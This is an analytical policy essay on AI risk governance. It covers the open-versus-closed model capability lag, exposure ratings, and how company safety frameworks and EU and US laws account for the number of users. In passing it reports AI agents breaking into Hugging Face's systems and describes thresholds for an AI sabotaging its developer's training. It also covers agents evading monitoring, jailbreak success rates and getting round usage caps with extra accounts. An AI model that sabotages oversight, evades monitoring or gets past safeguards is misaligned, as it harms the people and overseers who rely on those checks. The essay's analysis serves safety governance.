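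A limit on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps, protects the public from a particular ability only until an open model has it too. The delay has recently been a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on December 3. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out that week and scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, the best Chinese and American open models were about three months apart.

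These lags depend on how they are measured. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up slightly from three in its previous estimate. For each day, it looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores, than the best open model available on the day being measured. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

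Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used a different method, comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. For open models, task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the trends are based on a small number of models, and Epoch's figures don't show the gap narrowing.

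The true gap may be wider than most of these estimates, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The comparisons also can't include models that closed developers haven't released.

For misuse, the lag on the dangerous ability matters more than the average lag across abilities. AISI put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Kimi K3 had done much worse at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser than the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. Six months, give or take a few, is probably a fair planning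 figure for cybersecurity.

Suppose the 63 successes in the base case would occur evenly over a year, and that limits on the closed model prevent all of them until an equally capable open model appears. The limits prevent 21 successes in that year if the lag is four months, and 37 if it is seven. These lags don't include any time the developer spends testing the model internally before release.

The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. Mythos Preview had a limited release in April, and in September Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparably capable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3. In the meantime, Anthropic and its partners had found thousands of serious flaws. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is patched, and by late May few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had known patches.

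Defenders keep some advantage after the lag ends, because closed models have also improved by then. A bank that can check its software with this month's best model is better placed than an attacker using a model equivalent to last spring's best. This benefits only defenders who can get access and act on the results quickly, so a hospital that installs updates twice a year gains little.

Limits on closed models may also lengthen the lag, because caps and bans make distillation harder. How much they lengthen it is unclear, since the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude also do a lot of capable research themselves.

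### The case for openness

Open weights let outside researchers look for hidden flaws in a model and test its developer's claims without asking permission. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. AISI relies on open models for part of its own safety research, though it also warns about them.

Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling who uses AI and at what price. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model at 60% of the price. Users can adapt an open model to needs that a large company might ignore. For example, a broadcaster in northern New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

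The lack of logs hides misuse, but it may also be what a law firm or hospital wants for its confidential files. Nobody can switch the model off, so the organisations abroad that lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would have kept an open model whatever the US government decided.

Defenders also benefit from released weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They can both be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can put a new model to work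 and most ransomware victims do not.

Advocates of openness also argue that only added risk should count. If criminals can already do something with a search engine or an older open model, publishing another model that can do it changes little. Kapoor and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to compare them with existing tools and defences. This demand is sound, and it also applies to limits on hosted models, such as the order that stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 but not Kimi K2.7.

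The risk added by releasing a model's weights should be measured against what attackers can already obtain. In the summer of 2026, several closed models could write working exploits, but they had refusals, monitoring and vetted access, and most criminals could not freely use them for that purpose. Their existence therefore does not show that GLM-5.3 added nothing new. Measured this way, the first open model with a dangerous ability adds a lot of risk, and the fifth adds very little.

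Small additions can also build up. Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises expected successes by no more than 10% over the open models already available. Ten releases that each added the full 10% would all pass, yet together they would multiply expected successes by about 2.6. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. A simple remedy is to measure each release against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2026, as well as against the latest competitor.

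### Rating an open model

Under the carmakers' method, a developer could give every open model the highest exposure rating (E4) and the lowest controllability rating (C3) by default. Severity alone would then set the level. A model that could help cause deaths on a large scale would get the highest severity rating (S3) and level D, one that could cause serious but survivable injuries would get level C, and one that could cause only light injuries would get level B. A model that can't injure anyone, such as one that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone, would get no level at all, so the default is less drastic than it sounds.

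A lower exposure rating depends on the assumption that few people will use the model, which the developer can neither check nor enforce after releasing the weights. Even if a model has only 500 users in its first month, the developer can't prevent another 50 million from using it later. ISO's rule for doubtful cases also favours the higher class.

The best objection to rating controllability at its worst by default is that others besides the developer can prevent harm. A bank can stop a fraudulent transfer, a software company can patch a flaw, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, all without access to the model. A default rating leaves out these defences and doesn't change when they improve. It would also rate a harmless copy of existing tools as severely as a real advance, because the car ratings measure the whole hazard rather than what one more product adds to it.

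This objection is much stronger against the controllability rating than against the exposure rating. Outside defences can count as external measures in ISO's sense because they are separate from the model and a downloaded copy can't switch them off. A developer should be able to claim a better controllability rating if it can show that such defences work against the specific harm, for example that suppliers screen nearly all DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The exposure rating should stay at its highest level. Most people may be unable to run a large model this year, but the weights will still be available when cheaper hardware can handle them.

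## How company frameworks and laws take scale into account

An exposure rating would be new to the AI industry, for both open and hosted models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all base their safety frameworks on capability tiers, which group models by what they can do, and none ties a duty to a specific number of users. Scale affects their decisions mostly later, when staff choose safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. European law does use user numbers, but the law that relies on them most wasn't written for AI models.

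### Scale as a trigger

The claim that capability tiers leave out exposure is true of OpenAI and needs some qualification for the other three companies.

OpenAI's High and Critical tiers depend on capability alone. So do the tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, but sets no capability tiers for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing beforehand. That seems right, because the harm from a propaganda campaign depends heavily on how many people see it, which a laboratory test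 can't measure.

OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how it is deployed. Its examples are letting customers retrain the model, releasing the weights and adding major features, but not an increase in users, such as from one million to 100 million.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four "capability or usage" thresholds, and usage matters most clearly in the one on sabotage by the AI itself. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could be below the threshold in a small trial and above it a year later, once it writes and reviews much of a company's code. Anthropic expects AI companies to reach this threshold first, because their models could interfere with the training and testing of later ones.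 The threshold does depend on exposure, but in the sense of what the model can reach, not how many members of the public use it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar exception. Its thresholds depend on what a model can do, except for one of the AI research thresholds. A model crosses that one only if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result, so a model that nobody uses can't cross it, however capable it is.

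Google DeepMind can also skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Its reviewers must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. This is sensible because reviewers who assume the worst about capability don't need to measure it. But they have to be right about who will get access. Anthropic also thought it knew who could use Mythos Preview, but uninvited users had access to it on the day of the announcement.

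Meta goes furthest in taking scale into account. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff record at the start of a project which of five kinds of deployment they plan: internal, limited, controlled, closed or open. The plan affects the risk rating. For cybersecurity, Meta tests the base model if only its own staff will use it, and adds tools and supporting software if customers will use it through an app or API. If the public will get the weights, Meta also retrains the model for the test. The same model could therefore be rated "moderate" if offered through an API but "high" if its weights are released.

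Meta's first cybersecurity test also gives a model ten tries at simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" for that deployment and holds the deployment back until harder tests are complete. If the tries were independent and equally difficult, a 75% chance of success within ten tries would mean about a 13% chance on each try. The test therefore measures what a persistent user could get, which is closer to actual misuse than a single attempt.

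Meta's classes describe the form of access, though, and deployments in the same class can reach very different numbers of people. A "controlled" deployment goes to a limited percentage of a product's users, for instance to compare two versions. One per cent of a product with three billion users is 30 million people, three times the user base in the base case. Meta commits to a preliminary assessment before such a trial only if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than the models it has already deployed. It would be better to limit these trials to an absolute number of users.

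### Scale in safeguards and remaining risk

Companies pay more attention to exposure when they choose safeguards. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase it doesn't define. Against malicious users, it accepts three kinds of argument: that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Under the third, OpenAI lists widening access in steps, checking identities and setting different rate limits for different users. It also suggests having testers try to open accounts without detection, which is a good test because a person with many accounts can get around a cap on each one.

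Anthropic has varied its safeguards by audience since October 2024. It required intensive attack testing before general access, but allowed a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. At the time, it planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work.

In May 2025, Anthropic used an argument about exposure to narrow its security standard. It stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, partly because few employees could steal a model. It also reasoned that its biological threat scenario required many people to have an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The second point is fair, but the first overlooks how many people could end up with the model after a single theft. One employee could post a stolen copy publicly, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA.

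Meta matches its attack tests to the planned release. It assumes that attackers can only send prompts to a closed model, but can also retrain a model with open weights. For biology, for example, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under attack. It may require more if the planned deployment increases the risk.

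The 40% figure looks low for a public model. If 60% of attacks succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. One answer isn't nearly enough to build a weapon, but refusals this weak would do little to protect a service with millions of users.

Most of the companies consider scale explicitly when they judge how much risk remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind considers "the scope of the deployment" and reasons that small, private releases may pose substantially less risk than large, public ones. It also considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models, which is evidence about the share of users who are malicious. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, and adapts its safeguards to how it plans to distribute the model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that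 covers all its public models and some internal ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It promises to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, but its list of required contents doesn't specifically include the number of users.

| Framework | Does scale affect the trigger? | Does it affect the safeguards? | Does it affect the judgement of remaining risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
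| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Yes, through trusted access and large-scale internal use | Yes, through the planned deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | Yes, through the release strategy | Yes, through the scale of harm |
| Anthropic | Mainly for sabotage by the AI, through reliance and access | Yes, for trusted and internal users | Not specifically |
| Google DeepMind | Only for one AI research threshold, through actual use | Yes, mainly by separating internal from external use | Yes, through the scope of deployment |
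| Meta | Yes, through the form of release | Yes | Yes, through the form of release |

All these judgements lack a number to compare the result with. In a 2025 assessment, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks between 8% and 35% against risk-management practice in older safety-critical industries. One of the most common gaps in risk analysis was the lack of a quantitative limit on acceptable risk. Without one, a company can say that a small release is safer than a large one, but nobody can say what size of release is too large. The FAA's guideline of three expected deaths across a fleet is crude, but engineers can use it to tell when the number of aircraft matters.

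A company can also limit exposure without crossing a threshold. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy explicitly allows it to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

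### European laws that count users

Williams and Freund point out that AI laws in California, New York and the European Union build on company frameworks. The EU's AI Act also starts from capability, but it has a second route that takes account of reach.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

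Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test performance. The other two concern reach: the number of registered end users, and the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access. Reaching that number doesn't trigger the duties by itself, because the Commission still has to weigh the evidence and designate the model.

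A large user base can therefore bring a smaller model under the rules, but a powerful model stays covered because of its capabilities even if it has few customers. This is the right approach for severe misuse, because a developer could easily add customers after a regulator had granted an exemption.

The criterion is still a rough measure. A freelance translator and a bank with 20 million customers each count as one business user. People who download open weights don't have to register, so an open model could spread across the EU with almost no registered users. For such models, the Commission would have to rely on the other criteria or on imperfect estimates from downloads and hosting companies.

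The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, treats exposure in more detail. Its examples of safety measures include staged access, such as limiting an API to vetted users, expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, or withholding the weights at first. Its list of factors for developers to consider includes the number of business and end users, counting people who use the model inside another company's product, and the potential number, ability and motivation of malicious users. These are most of the inputs to the base case, but the Code doesn't specify how to combine them or at what point the total becomes unacceptable.

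The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, sets a much firmer threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms and search engines that reach it count as very large. Every year, they must assess the risks they pose to society, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. A service's capabilities hardly matter, so an online clothes shop can qualify.

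A service can cross such a line quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and 120.4 million in the six months to September. The duties start only after the Commission designates the service, and in late 2025 it was still assessing whether to do so. One difficulty is that the DSA covers platforms and search engines, and a chatbot only partly resembles either.

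The DSA is easier to apply to a chatbot inside a designated platform. The Commission had designated X because of its size long before Grok began editing photographs to undress people, so it could investigate under the DSA in January 2026 without first deciding what kind of service Grok was.

Europe regulates both capability and reach, but mostly through separate laws that impose different duties. Neither law requires stronger safeguards specifically because a model is both dangerous and widely used.

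California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act measures a developer's size by revenue instead. It requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to exposure, because a small company might have millions of people using a free model, and a rich company's model has no public users until it is released.

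### The American review before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a model's release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company considering the voluntary review therefore knows that the government also has mandatory powers it can use if it objects to a release.

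GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the more cooperative version. Its preview lasted 13 days, well under the 30-day maximum, and also served as the first stage of a rollout.

A 30-day review before release is useful for testing what a model can do, but officials learn much less from it about what will happen when millions of people use the model, because it has almost no users at that point. A review designed around exposure would continue after release, with a second decision at, say, one million users and a third at 50 million. At each point, the developer would have to show what its monitoring had found.

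### Proposals for rating exposure

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Kembery and Reed argued that companies already knew that risk depended on who got what kind of access, but decided on access in an ad hoc and opaque way. They proposed "responsible access policies", under which a company would test what its model can do with each kind of access, assess the risk from different categories of user, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access.

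The trusted-access programmes of 2026 have put parts of Kembery and Reed's proposal into practice. OpenAI tested how many advanced attack requests its models complete at each access level, which is the kind of comparison they wanted. The advance commitments are still weak, because customers can't know beforehand exactly what would lead Anthropic to withdraw access.

A proposal from October 2026 would have regulators run the access tiers. The main attraction is that a regulator could add up exposure across companies that each look small on their own. The regulator could also hear appeals from applicants a developer has rejected.

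But a regulator that approves each user would need a lot of sensitive data and would probably be slow. Anthropic aims to answer some applicants within two days, which few public agencies could match. Approval by a regulator would also give one government control over defenders in other countries, and the June suspension showed how bluntly a government can use that control. It would be better for regulators to define the classes, audit the evidence and hear appeals, while developers handle individual applications.

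### Capability and exposure in one table

A simple way to combine the two ratings is to keep capability tiers as they are and add an exposure class for each form of release. The capability tier would still set the minimum protections, such as security for the weights, because the risk of theft doesn't depend on how many customers the model has. The exposure class would determine what further evidence the developer needs before releasing the model in that form.

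Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they belong in the same capability column. On OpenAI's scale, that model would probably be at least High in cybersecurity, and the table places it there.

| Exposure class | Below High | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Ordinary testing | A record of what the agents can reach and how fast staff can stop them | The same record, plus tests of whether agents can evade monitoring, before development continues |
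| Vetted users | Ordinary testing | Mythos 5: measured rates of misuse, account theft and access through contractors | The same rates, plus monitoring that can stop an attack in progress |
| Public hosted access | Accident rates from a staged rollout | Fable 5: attack tests showing that safeguards hold for the expected number of attempts | The same tests by outsiders with the resources of a state |
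| Open weights | Tests showing that the model stays below High after retraining | An open equivalent: proof that outside defences work without the developer's help | Probably no evidence available today |

In the base case, the evidence a developer needs varies widely within the High column. If society accepts a 1% chance of one catastrophic success, a developer that gives 5,000 vetted users a model with almost no safeguards has to show that the chance of any malicious person getting access, including through a stolen account, is below 1%. The strength of the model's refusals hardly matters. The developer needs figures on account theft and a convincing list of everyone who can reach the model. Anthropic apparently lacked such a list for Mythos Preview in April.

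For a public model with 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, the evidence has to be about the safeguards. If the malicious users make 1,000 attempts each, they make 100,000 in total, so each attempt may have at most about a one in 10 million chance of success. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million failed test attacks to support that figure directly. Human testers can't run that many, and automated tests would count only if they resembled what real attackers try.

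Limits on use make it easier to show that safeguards are strong enough. If fast bans hold each malicious user to ten attempts in total, the safeguards can be a hundred times weaker for the same risk, and 300,000 failed test attacks would be enough evidence. But the developer would then need separate evidence that banned users can't return with new accounts. A usage cap should count in the assessment only if someone has tested whether users can get around it.

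Publishing an equally capable model's weights would invalidate most of this evidence, because users could bypass both the refusals and the caps. If 100 malicious people used the model, the developer would have to show that each had at most about a one in 10,000 chance of ever succeeding. For a biological threat, it might do so by filtering the training data and pointing to suppliers that screen orders for dangerous DNA. For cybersecurity, it would have to show that defenders patch flaws faster than attackers can use the model to exploit them, which was far from true of open-source software in May 2026.

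The last cell also depends on which rival models are already available. If an earlier open model has the same dangerous ability, the table should record that the new release adds little risk. The cell still shouldn't change to "safe", because the total risk hasn't fallen.

A Critical model can also end up in a cell that looks alarming. OpenAI released Astra to the public when it was rated Critical in cybersecurity. Under a two-way table, OpenAI would have had to justify the public version and the testers' version separately. That would have been useful because an outsider can't tell from a single rating which version poses more risk.

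### Objections to an exposure rating

A developer might under-report its exposure to avoid duties. It could count accounts rather than the people using them, leave out customers who reach the model through a reseller, or divide its users into groups that each look small. Car safety's rules on fine slicing address the last tactic. A case under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a precedent for the other two. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, calculated that only about 30 million of its users counted towards the DSA's threshold, because the others were buying Zalando's own goods. The European Commission counted all 83 million. In 2025 the EU's General Court agreed with the Commission, because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own products. An AI regulator could similarly put a model in the highest plausible class until the developer proves that it belongs in a lower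 one.

A developer can legitimately escape a duty by actually reducing its exposure. If it turns away nine million users because it can't yet justify serving them, the rule has achieved its purpose. But a company could abuse the rule by reducing its numbers for the assessment and then letting them rise again. The DSA also guards against this, since a designated service loses its status only after a full year below the threshold.

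Exposure can also change after approval, far faster than a company can build safeguards. Between OpenAI's two reports, the average number of people using ChatGPT search in the EU nearly tripled, doubling about every four months. If a law requires a six-month average before an assessment can start, the assessment will come too late for a service growing at that rate.

Developers should approve a model only up to a stated level of exposure. A developer with evidence for 10 million users could start the next assessment at five million, which would leave about four months at that rate of growth. If the assessment wasn't finished when the model reached 10 million users, the developer would have to stop admitting new ones. This is easy for a hosted service, because the developer controls sign-ups. OpenAI already documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may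 no longer hold, and a maximum number of users would fit on that list. Nobody can enforce a maximum on a model with open weights, so those models have to start in the highest class.

A harder objection to answer is that a single user could cause a catastrophe. An exposure rating would make people less safe if it let a company weaken its biological safeguards because it had few customers.

That is a good reason never to lower the minimum protections because exposure is low, and the table doesn't lower them. But even when safeguards are strong, having fewer users makes a catastrophe less likely, and a framework that ignores the number of users gives a company no credit for keeping it low.
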